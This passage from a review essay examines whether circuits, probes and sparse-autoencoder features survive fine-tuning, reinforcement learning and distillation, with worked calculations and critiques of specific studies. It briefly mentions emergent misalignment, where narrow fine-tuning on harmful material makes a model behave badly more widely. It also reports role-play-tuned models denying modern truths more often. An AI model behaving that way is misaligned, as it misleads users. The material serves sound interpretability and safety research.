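Differences in ability, unit and cutoff don't obviously explain the effect of model size. Tigges and colleagues found that larger models had more stable circuits during pre-training, while Wang, Hu and colleagues found the highest change rates in their largest model. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) reports a sharper contrast for circuits involved in "us versus them" bias. After fine-tuning on Shakespeare, GPT-2 small kept 88% to 92% of its top 300 edges. GPT-2 Large kept 10% for prompts about outgroups, and Llama-2 kept 2% for prompts about ingroups, while Llama-3 kept about half in every condition. Three hundred edges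 are nearly 1% of those in GPT-2 small but a far smaller fraction of those in the other models, which may make the larger models' lists less stable. But that would not explain why Llama-2 lost almost all of its ingroup edges and kept a moderate share of its outgroup edges after the same training.

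## Which kinds of further training change circuits most?

Ideally, researchers would compare how much different kinds of training disturb circuits by training copies of one model on the same task with different methods, then using the same circuit search on each copy. Few studies come close to this. The most direct comparisons are between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning tends to do less damage to a model's older abilities.

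### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions. Their reinforcement learning used a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several of the model's answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average.

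They looked for circuits with differential binary masking, which gives each attention head a mask value m between 0 and 1. The model runs on a chemistry question, and each head's activation becomes

(1 − m) × (activation on this question) + m × (activation on an altered question)

The altered question might swap the answer labels or name a different molecule. An optimiser adjusts the masks to raise the probability of the answer the alteration calls for, while a penalty on the sum of the masks discourages the use of unnecessary heads. The method gradually pushes each mask towards 0 or 1, and the heads whose masks end near 1 form the circuit.

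The original model's circuit had 297 heads, just over half of the model's 576. That is a large circuit, so a good deal of overlap will occur by chance. A random set containing 46% of all heads will contain, on average, 46% of the heads in any given circuit. (The earlier formula for chance overlap gives Jaccard similarity, which also depends on the heads that only one circuit contains.)

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
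|---|---|---|
| Heads in the new circuit | about 265 (46.0%) | about 296 (51.4%) |
| Original circuit's heads retained | 52% | 68% |
| Retention expected by chance | 46% | 51% |
| Excess over chance | 6 points | 17 points |

Random sets of these sizes would typically differ from the expected values by about two points, so both models kept more of the circuit than chance predicts, though only slightly more in the supervised model. The correction also narrows the gap between the two models from 16 points to 11, because a larger circuit includes more of the original heads by chance.

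It is unclear how much of the remaining loss comes from training, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues do not report repeating the search on the unchanged model. If a second search of that model recovered only 70% of the heads found in the first, reinforcement learning would have changed almost nothing.

The reinforcement-learning model also started from the supervised one, so the comparison is between supervised fine-tuning alone and supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. If the first stage left 52% of the circuit and the second ended with 68%, reinforcement learning must have restored heads that the supervised stage had removed. The researchers suggest that such recovery is possible, because in one pair of runs retention rose from 69.8% after the first epoch to 72.5% after the second under reinforcement learning, but fell from 63.5% to 59.0% under supervised fine-tuning.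 However, their chart starts both runs at 100%, which doesn't fit a reinforcement-learning run that began from the supervised model.

The study measured circuits on the new task, chemistry questions, but measured forgetting on older abilities such as common sense, following instructions and writing code. It therefore doesn't show that the lost heads supported the lost abilities. Each model's own circuit reproduced that model's behaviour well, with faithfulness between 1.02 and 1.12, but the study didn't test whether the original circuit also worked in the trained models. The results come from one model and one training task.

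In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) started each method from the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and trained on the same mathematics dataset. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit every 100 steps. Supervised fine-tuning added many new attention heads to the circuit, about half of them within the first 100 steps, and most stayed until the end. GRPO added fewer, and their number rose and fell with the reward. The 3-billion-parameter model showed a similar contrast, although the two studies used different search methods.

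However, some of the new heads may have entered the circuit because the text changed, even if their weights did not. Park and colleagues built the prompts for their circuits from the models' own answers, and a model trained to reason at length opens its answers differently from the original. To separate the effects of text and weights, a researcher would have to run both models on the same text, as the protocol requires.

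### Does staying close to the original outputs protect a model?

A leading explanation for why models forget less under reinforcement learning concerns their outputs, not their circuits. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning keeps a model's policy (its probabilities for possible answers) close to the original because the model learns from answers it already tends to give.

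Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and the model gives A with probability 0.6, B with 0.2 and a wrong answer with 0.2. Removing the wrong answer and rescaling the rest gives 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. Of all the policies that are always right, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original, 0.22. Supervised training on a dataset that always gives B as the label would move the model toward a policy that is also always right but has a divergence of 1.61.

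Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning and dozens with supervised fine-tuning, then compared their scores on the new task with their scores on older benchmarks. Three of the four tasks used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and one of these three came from the same collection of science questions that Rojas Nunez and colleagues used. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with little loss on the older benchmarks, while supervised fine-tuning caused larger losses. The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

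In a small image-recognition network, which the researchers could train to completion, the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Changes in the network's weights explained 34% to 58%, depending on how the researchers measured them, and changes in its activations explained 52% to 55%. The researchers also built a supervised dataset whose labels kept the divergence as small as possible. Training on this dataset caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

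A further experiment found that using the model's own answers did more to protect older abilities than penalising wrong answers. Training only on the model's own correct answers protected those abilities about as well as GRPO, while a method that penalised wrong answers but took its examples from elsewhere behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues found that their reinforcement-learning model diverged further from the original than their supervised model did, yet kept more of the circuit and more of the older abilities. This doesn't refute the rule that Shenfeld and colleagues propose, because they measured divergence on the older tasks and the rule concerns divergence on the new one. A model could stay close to its original policy on chemistry questions and move further away on requests for code, or the reverse. The result does show that output divergence on the older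 tasks poorly predicted circuit loss in this case.

We also can't tell whether preserved circuits are why a small divergence prevents forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues did not examine circuits, and they say a mechanistic explanation is still missing. A better test would be to train many models independently, measure divergence on both sets of tasks, and check whether the circuits behind the old abilities still work.

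### How much do the number of changed weights tell us?

Reinforcement learning also seems to alter fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning and preference optimisation left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 6% to 15% unchanged.

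Here too, the source of the training data seems to matter more than the training method. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 91% of the weights unchanged, compared with about 7% for preference optimisation on unfamiliar data.

Much of the apparent sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually run models in bfloat16, a number format that stores only two or three significant digits. According to Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, about 99% of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, but an update smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size usually disappears when the weight is rounded. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008. At a typical learning rate, one update is about 0.000003, so it would take some 26 updates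 in the same direction to change the rounded value. (Training software often keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which small updates can add up.)

When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in a more precise number format, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, likewise found that the sparsity largely disappeared at a higher learning rate. Using a measure designed for bfloat16, they found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

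Besides rounding, the starting model also seems to influence which weights reinforcement learning changes. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, the sets of changed weights had a Jaccard similarity of 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. Reinforcement learning tended not to change the weights that contribute most to each matrix's main directions, whereas supervised fine-tuning tended to change them.

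Circuits can change even when training alters only a small share of a model's weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found the changes spread across almost every matrix in the model, so nearly every head probably receives some. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared four pairs of models, before and after training. They scored each model's edges using edge attribution patching on mathematics problems that both models in a pair solved. For one of these pairs, from DeepSeek, Mukherjee and colleagues found that 68.5% of the weights were unchanged. Yet on one set of problems, the average strength of its edges rose by 4% to 19%, depending on how much of each answer the researchers analysed.

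The effect was less consistent on a set of college problems, where the same pair's average edge strength fell in three of four measurements. Preference optimisation had weak or mixed effects. Zhang and colleagues did not make the same comparison for supervised fine-tuning, so their results show that reinforcement learning can alter circuits, but not that it alters them less than supervised fine-tuning does.

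Different learning rates could also explain the difference between the methods. Miahi and Belilovsky note that reinforcement learning typically uses smaller learning rates because large updates make it unstable. In the counting experiments described earlier, a higher learning rate damaged old mechanisms under the same training method. A fair comparison would therefore vary the learning rate for each method and compare models that learned the new task equally well.

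### Converting a model to work in a different order

A more drastic kind of training changes how a model generates text. The models discussed so far are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model instead starts with blanks and fills them in over one or more steps, using the text on both sides. Developers can convert an autoregressive model into a masked diffusion model by training it further on partly blanked-out text.

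Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied the conversion of Qwen2.5-7B to Dream and of LLaMA-2-7B to DiffuLLaMA. They chose two tasks that depend mainly on earlier text, IOI and greater-than, and two that also depend on later text, Countdown and semantic infilling. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 4, 6 and 8 with 6 × (8 − 4). In semantic infilling, it supplies a missing phrase in the middle of a sentence. To check this grouping, they measured how much a diffusion model's uncertainty about a token fell when the model could also see the text after that token.

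For each model and task, they used EAP-IG to find the 1,000 highest-scoring edges on 500 prompts that both models in the pair answered correctly. They then measured Jaccard similarity and the circuit's average depth:

average depth = Σ (layer number × importance of that layer) / Σ (importance of that layer)

| Task | Edge similarity, Qwen to Dream | Average layer | Edge similarity, LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA | Average layer |
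|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Greater-than | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Semantic infilling | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

The Countdown circuit changed most clearly. Qwen and Dream shared only about 16 of their 1,000 edges, and the important computation moved from the middle of the network to the early layers. On IOI they shared about 324 edges, and the circuit stayed in the later layers. Disabling the shared edges cut IOI accuracy to 28%, while disabling equally many unshared ones left it at 92%, which suggests the shared edges still mattered.

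The shift in depth separates the two groups of tasks better than edge similarity does, because for Qwen and Dream edge similarity is higher on infilling than on IOI. The shift was 9 to 12 layers on Countdown and infilling, 4 to 6 on greater-than, and slightly in the opposite direction on IOI. It persisted when Kong and colleagues kept anywhere from 50 to 1,000 edges, whereas using a different kind of corrupted prompt for IOI raised edge similarity from 0.19 to 0.39.

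On Countdown, disabling selected components in layers 2 to 8 of the diffusion model cut accuracy from 91% to 35%, while disabling control components cut it only to 89%. This is good evidence that the diffusion model depends on the selected components. Kong and colleagues report no matching test on the autoregressive model, so the result doesn't show that the autoregressive model depended on them less.

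Which circuits survive further training may depend on how well the starting model did the task rather than on the kind of task. The starting models answered about 95% of IOI and greater-than prompts correctly, but only 63% to 64% of the infilling prompts and 24% to 25% of the Countdown problems. As in the study of arithmetic, the circuits that changed most were for tasks the starting model did less well. Using only prompts that both models solved reduces this confound, but a model that solves a quarter of the Countdown problems may still lack a dependable mechanism for them.

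Conversion probably changes circuits more than ordinary instruction tuning does. The base and instruction-tuned models mentioned earlier shared more of their top 1,000 edges than any pair here. But those models were tested on other tasks, and fine-tuning on Shakespeare also replaced most of the top edges in some cases. Conversion changes the training data, the objective and the way the model generates text at once, so we can't tell from this study which of these matters most.

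### Predicting the new mechanism before training

If the starting model influences where training makes its changes, it might be possible to predict the tuned model's mechanism in advance. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, attempted this with Mistral-7B. They first ran a very small trial of supervised fine-tuning, using 1% of the data and 1% of the usual learning rate. They then extrapolated from the change it produced:

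predicted score = current score + ½ × [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] × KΔθ

θ stands for the starting weights and Δθ for the change made by the trial. S is how quickly a component's importance changes as the weights change, and K is how many times further full training is expected to go. Suppose a component has a score of 0.10, which rises by 0.02 per trial-sized step at the start and by an estimated 0.01 per step at the end. With K = 20, its predicted score is 0.10 + ½ × (0.02 + 0.01) × 20 = 0.40. Because the right K is uncertain, they averaged predictions over ten values.

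The researchers tested the predictions against a fully tuned model. The table gives the share of that model's 50 most important components that also appeared in each predicted top 50. A component here is a single weight matrix, such as one of the four in an attention head.

| Task | Ranking from the starting model | Ranking after the small trial | Extrapolated ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction (repeating an earlier pattern) | 22% | 18% | 28% |
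| Choosing "he" or "she" | 18% | 22% | 36% |
| IOI | 20% | 22% | 32% |
| Completing code documentation | 24% | 22% | 28% |

The extrapolation did better on every task, but it still missed about two thirds of the top 50. On code documentation, it found only two more components than the starting model's ranking did. Results for individual neurons were similar, with overlaps of 30% to 34% for the extrapolated ranking and 20% to 26% for the starting model's.

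Chen and colleagues chose the range of K for each task by checking which values gave the best overlap with the fully tuned model, so these predictions were not strictly made in advance. The probe they trained to choose K automatically also used overlap with the tuned model as its training target. A stricter test would fix the rule for choosing K on some tasks, then apply it to others whose tuned models were not used to develop it.

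The top 50 components may also be the wrong list to compare, because the first ten accounted for nearly 90% of the total effect in the predicted rankings and the rest had little influence. Without a comparison between two separate full training runs, we don't know how much overlap even a perfect method could achieve.

A modest prediction can still help decide where to concentrate training. Chen and colleagues gave more LoRA capacity to the components they predicted would matter, and accuracy on arithmetic reached 100%. It was 83.5% when they used the starting model's ranking and 76.4% when they assigned the same capacities at random. But the ranking taken directly after the small trial gave 99.6%, so the extrapolation added little on these problems. It helped more on harder ones, with up to seven digits or six steps, where accuracy with the other two rankings fell sharply.

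## Do features and probes still work after fine-tuning?

Many practical tools depend on directions in activation space rather than on a whole circuit. A company might use a probe to detect harmful requests, or a sparse autoencoder to label the concepts a model is representing. Training these tools takes labelled data or a lot of compute, so companies would like to keep using them after the model is fine-tuned.

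### A probe for harmful requests

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied each probe, unchanged, to two models derived from the same base. One was the developer's instruction-tuned version, and the other was a distilled model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1. Each distilled model has the same architecture as its base, so their layers correspond.

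The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that contain the same alarming words. For example, "kill" appears in a safe request about a Python process and in an unsafe one about a person. Tsatsos averaged each prompt's residual stream over the last eight tokens at one layer and fitted a linear classifier, the probe, to these averages. Tsatsos always tested the probe on a type of prompt that was absent from its training data.

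The table gives each probe's AUC, which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen unsafe prompt higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. "Rotation" is the angle between the two models' safety directions. A model's safety direction runs from its average activation on safe prompts to its average activation on unsafe ones.

| Base model (AUC of its own probe) | Tuned model | Base model's probe | Retrained probe | Rotation |
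|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | Distilled | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| | Instruction-tuned | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908) | Distilled | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| | Instruction-tuned | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | Distilled | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| | Instruction-tuned | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | Distilled | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
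| | Instruction-tuned | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

Moving a probe to a tuned model changed its AUC by −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts, from the OR-Bench benchmark, the change ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

As with circuits, a probe transferred from the base model should also be compared with one retrained on the tuned model. The retrained probes scored 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the transferred ones on XSTest. On OR-Bench, the gap reached about 0.06 for the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. Some tuned models apparently separate the two kinds of prompt better than their base models, and a transferred probe captures only part of the improvement.

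The results don't establish equivalence. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval for the change in AUC extends to a loss of 0.045. Tsatsos adds that these intervals are too narrow, because the eight rounds of testing shared most of their training prompts.

A preliminary run included models trained by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, and the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these models out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether probes still work after a model changes.

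### Why rotation need not break a probe

A rotation of 35° sounds large enough to matter, but it has a modest effect on AUC. Suppose that the probe's scores for safe and unsafe prompts follow two normal distributions with the same standard deviation. Let d be the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations. Then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A separation of 2 gives an AUC of 0.921.

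If the activations for each kind of prompt form a round cloud, rotating the safety direction by an angle θ away from the probe's direction multiplies the separation by cos θ. For 35° this is 0.82, so a separation of 2 falls to 1.64 and the AUC falls to 0.877. In the distilled models, the transferred probes kept more of the separation than this rule predicts, reaching 88% to 98% of the retrained probes' separation. A probe that keeps 95% of a separation of 2 has an AUC of 0.910, only 0.011 below the original.

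A direction can also rotate without making the old probe less accurate. Suppose that unsafe and safe prompts differ on average by 2 units along one coordinate in the base model, and that the probe reads only this coordinate. Fine-tuning preserves this difference and adds one of 1.15 units along a second coordinate. The safety direction has now rotated by 30°, but the old probe works exactly as before. If the standard deviation is 1 along both coordinates, a retrained probe that uses both could reach a separation of 2.31, and the old probe achieves 87% of that. If the standard deviation along the second coordinate is 2 instead, the retrained probe gains less from it and reaches only 2.08, of which the old probe achieves 96%.

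Tsatsos also checked whether the safety direction had rotated unusually far by comparing it with 38 control directions, built from labels unrelated to safety. For 35 of them, the labels came from splitting the eight groups of prompts into two sets of four in every way. The other three used whether a prompt was longer than the median, began with "How", or contained a capitalised word after the first. Under distillation, the control directions rotated about as far as the safety direction, and the length direction rotated further in every family. The rotation therefore seems to be a general effect of distillation on these models.

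The angle by which a direction rotated was a poor guide to whether a probe still worked. Distillation rotated the safety direction by 30° to 35° and changed the AUC on XSTest by −0.011 to +0.010. The largest change in AUC, +0.027, came with a rotation of only 17°.

Other measures of geometric change have the same weakness. Tonmoy (2026), in *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, fine-tuned a text-search model in two ways that changed the geometry of its representations by equal amounts. Training it to match queries with relevant passages left its search performance about the same, but training it to fill in missing words in the same texts lowered a standard score for search results by 10 percentage points. The effect of a geometric change therefore depends on which distinctions it disturbs, not just on its size.

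When two models use different axes, a researcher can try to translate between them. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) fitted a linear map plus a constant shift between the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million and 160 million parameters. After translation, a probe trained on the smaller model was about as accurate on the larger model as one trained directly on the larger model. These models were trained separately, but the same method could show whether a probe fails after fine-tuning only because the axes moved.

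### Ranking, thresholds and false alarms

A probe that still works after fine-tuning can be of little use if it mainly detects alarming words. To check for this, Tsatsos trained classifiers on the text alone. The best one, which counted sequences of three to five characters, had an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest. Probes on the base models scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher.

The probes had a smaller advantage over the text classifier on OR-Bench, where the task was to separate toxic prompts from benign ones that sound harmful. The text classifier scored 0.640 and the four probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts but also 29% to 42% of the benign ones. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, such as a request for health tips. The probes seem to respond partly to how harmful a prompt sounds.

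On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. AUC may not reflect such a change because it depends only on how the probe ranks the prompts. If fine-tuning adds 1 to every prompt's score, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but more prompts cross a fixed threshold. Anyone reusing a probe after fine-tuning should therefore choose a new threshold using labelled prompts run through the tuned model.

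### Truth probes in models trained to play a role

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied probes that separate true statements from false ones. They fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with LoRA to answer as characters such as Charles Darwin, using 300 questions and answers per character. They tested whether a model that speaks as Darwin also represents Victorian errors as true.

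Their probe test resembles the protocol above, which crosses circuits and weights. For each of 30 characters, they trained a new probe on the tuned model, using the same true and false statements as for the original probe. They then scored 14,400 statements with each probe in each model. The table shows the average scores at layer 30, where a higher score means the probe rates the statement as more true.

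| | Original model's probe | Tuned model's probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.89 | −1.32 |
| Tuned model | −1.24 | −1.61 |

Changing the probe lowered the average score by 0.43 in the original model and by 0.36 in the tuned one. These shifts are similar, so the probes seem to differ mostly by a constant. Their directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.97, and for the Darwin model they ranked the statements almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.99). This is good evidence that the probe's direction changed little at this layer, although average scores don't measure how accurately a probe separates true statements from false ones.

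The similarity between the original and retrained probes depends on the layer. Sturgeon and colleagues compare the 0.97 for role-play, which comes from a different layer, with about 0.58 for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly more widely. But the 0.58 was measured at layer 56, where the similarity for role-play averaged 0.82 across 15 historical characters. Role-play still has the higher similarity when both are measured at layer 56, but the difference is smaller.

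A probe can also fail when the input format changes. A probe trained on plain statements did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30 when the same kind of statement appeared in chat format, but it had an AUC of 0.92 at layer 56. Agreement between two probes at layer 30 therefore doesn't show that either would distinguish true statements from false ones in a conversation.

A more thorough kind of character training rotated the truth direction further, to a similarity of 0.40 at layer 56. It combined preference optimisation with training on self-descriptions written in character. Here the choice of probe affected the conclusions:

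- Both probes showed the tuned model moving falsehoods that the character would have believed towards the true end of the scale, relative to other falsehoods on similar topics.
- Only the retrained probe showed it moving modern truths that the character's era rejected towards the false end.

The tuned model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original did, which is consistent with the retrained probe's result. The old probe alone would have missed this change. A retrained probe alone cannot show that the old representation survived, because it can use any direction that separates the labels, so a study of stability needs both probes.

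### Do sparse autoencoders transfer?

A probe tests one concept at a time, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) tests thousands of candidate features together. Its two layers turn an activation x into feature values h, then into a reconstruction x̂:

h = σ(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

The encoder weights W_E and the function σ determine which features are active and how strongly. Each column of the decoder weights W_D is the direction of one feature, and b_E and b_D are constants. Training reduces the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² while keeping few features active, either by penalizing the values in h or by limiting how many can be nonzero.

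Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained separate SAEs on the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B. They replaced the chat model's activations at layer 16 with each SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. The standard score is

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_clean)

where L_clean is the unaltered model's prediction loss, L_SAE is the loss with the reconstruction, and L_zero is the loss when the activation is set to zero. The base model's SAE recovered 98.85%, against 99.01% for the chat model's own.

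The comparison between the two SAEs is more informative than the high percentages, because setting the whole residual stream to zero raises the loss from 1.70 to 10.37, and almost any sensible reconstruction will recover most of that difference. The two SAEs gave losses of about 1.80 and 1.79, so both made the model slightly worse at predicting text, by nearly the same amount.

Kissane and colleagues had to exclude fewer than 1% of activations. These were unusually large and occurred mostly at the start of the text or at line breaks. SAEs reconstructed them very badly when moved to the other model, and the errors spread through later layers. Training the base SAE on a further 5 million tokens of chat-model activations solved the problem. The resulting SAE performed about as well as one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens.

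Transfer also worked for the small model Qwen1.5-0.5B, but it failed for Gemma v1 2B. Kissane and colleagues attribute the failure to an unusually large difference between the weights of Gemma's base and chat versions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* found signs that some features of a Gemma 2B model may still transfer even when the SAE's overall reconstruction is poor.

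Compression is a milder test than fine-tuning in at least one respect. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half the weights in the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, choosing weights that were small or received weak inputs. They did not retrain the models afterwards, so the models could not learn new directions. SAEs trained on the original models performed only slightly worse than SAEs trained on the compressed ones.

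### Familiar features in new combinations

Good reconstruction shows that an SAE's directions can still describe the activations, but the model may use those directions on different inputs than before. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) calls this "feature drift" and looks for it in six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

Moving a base model's SAE from ordinary web text to conversations, with the model unchanged, increased the unexplained variation by about 5%. Switching to the chat model's activations on the same conversations added another 2% to 3%. The new text therefore accounted for most of the total increase of 7% to 8%, and the new weights for the rest. The increase was small at both steps for the Qwen models, perhaps because their base versions had already been trained on many conversations.

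To measure drift, they ran both models on the same web text and selected tokens whose activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. They then calculated two ratios:

- The *explained ratio* is the SAE's error in reconstructing the chat activation divided by the squared difference between the chat and base activations. It ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was.
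- The *intersection ratio* is the Jaccard similarity between the sets of features active in the two models. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, so at least half of the features active in either model were active in only one of them.

Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts more than it creates new ones. The two ratios support this less strongly than they appear to, because selecting tokens that had moved a long way makes the denominator of the explained ratio large and a low overlap likely. Their case study provides stronger evidence, since intervening on features associated with refusal changed the chat model's behaviour. Crosscoder analysis in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* also suggests that fine-tuning for reasoning largely repurposes features the base model already has.

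SAE features can diverge even when the raw activations remain very similar. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compares the activations of Gemma 3 1B before and after fine-tuning on four tasks. For the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the cosine similarity of the raw activations at layer 22 was still 0.960 at the end of training, but the similarity of their SAE features had fallen to 0.557. At layer 7, the figures were 0.996 and 0.874.

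Neither measure is reliable alone. A few large coordinates can dominate raw cosine similarity. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, even though their second coordinates have opposite signs. SAE features can exaggerate a change because each one switches on at a threshold. If the threshold is 1.00, a shift from 0.99 to 1.01 turns the feature on. A useful control would add random changes of the same size to the original activations. If those disturb the features just as much, the low similarity is only weak evidence of an effect specific to fine-tuning.

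Researchers can also continue training the original model's SAE on the tuned model and compare each feature's direction before and after, a method called stage-wise model diffing. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a Llama model trained to answer questions about images. When the SAE adapted only to text tokens, its feature directions stayed close to the originals in every layer. Adapting it to image tokens rotated them greatly in the early layers. An SAE's features can therefore look stable or unstable in the same tuned model, depending on the inputs used to adapt it.

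### Which features are new?

An SAE trained on the base model cannot easily show whether fine-tuning added a feature, because its dictionary is fixed. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models at once. Each feature j has a single activation f_j for a given input but two directions, one for each model, so the reconstructions (leaving out constant terms) are

base activation ≈ Σ f_j d_j(base)

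chat activation ≈ Σ f_j d_j(chat)

A feature that both models use should have a substantial direction vector for each model. If the base model's vector shrinks to almost zero, the feature helps reconstruct only the chat model's activations, and researchers label it "chat-only".

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many such labels are wrong. The original type of crosscoder keeps its features sparse with a penalty of

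f_j × (‖d_j(base)‖ + ‖d_j(chat)‖)

for each feature. This causes two errors. If a concept is present but weak in the base model, the penalty can push its base vector all the way to zero. The crosscoder can also split a shared concept in two. Suppose that both models represent the concept with a vector of length 1. One shared feature with an activation of 1 costs 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature cost 1 each, which also makes 2, so nothing in the penalty discourages the split.

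The BatchTopK method solves this by limiting the number of active features instead. Splitting a shared feature then uses two of the limited places rather than one, which discourages splitting. To check the labels, Minder and colleagues measured how well each chat-only feature explained the base model's activations, including the part that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only features from the original type of crosscoder failed this check, while most of those from the BatchTopK version passed.

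The surviving features include some that respond to false statements by the user, questions about the model's own emotions, and requests for harmful instructions. These features also affect the output. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features that the BatchTopK crosscoder ranked as most specific to chat. They added features from this list to the base model's activations and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Over nine tokens near the start of the answer, adding the upper half of the list closed 50% of the gap in KL divergence between the altered model and the real chat model, while adding the lower half closed only 6%.

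This doesn't settle whether fine-tuning created these features. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has begun to respond to different inputs, a change Galichin and colleagues call drift. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Little in a base model's training would make it respond to those markers, so an old feature that becomes active there after fine-tuning might look new. One could investigate this by searching a wide range of ordinary text for passages where the base model's activations vary along the feature's direction, then intervening on that direction to see whether it affects the base model's output.

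### The same direction with a different use

Even if a feature keeps its direction and responds to the same inputs, later components may use it differently. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* describes a hypothetical language model with a thousand features for animals, such as "elephant" and "giraffe". Such a model might represent an elephant as the sum of ten attributes, including grey, big and mammal, and one circuit might use that sum to answer that elephants are afraid of mice.

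A developer then fine-tunes the model on the Scrabble scores of animal names. The new data contain nothing about animals' fears, so the old circuit may keep using the original ten attributes. A new circuit might use those ten plus an eleventh, "high-scoring word". If the attributes are equally strong and at right angles, the two circuits' directions have a cosine similarity of √(10/11), or about 0.95. A researcher might well label both directions "elephant" and conclude that the feature had not changed, although the circuits now depend on different information.

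Researchers would have no reason to look further based on a similarity of 0.95 alone, even if a sufficiently precise tool would register two related directions and any feature might shift slightly during fine-tuning. That similarity is higher than many of those reported above for probes that still work. A probe for elephants would also succeed in both models, because the activations still contain the information.

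A researcher could test for the difference by removing only the "high-scoring word" component from the tuned model's activations on a prompt about elephants. If the account above is right, the answer about mice should stay the same while the answer about Scrabble changes. Path patching could then show which later model components respond to the removal.

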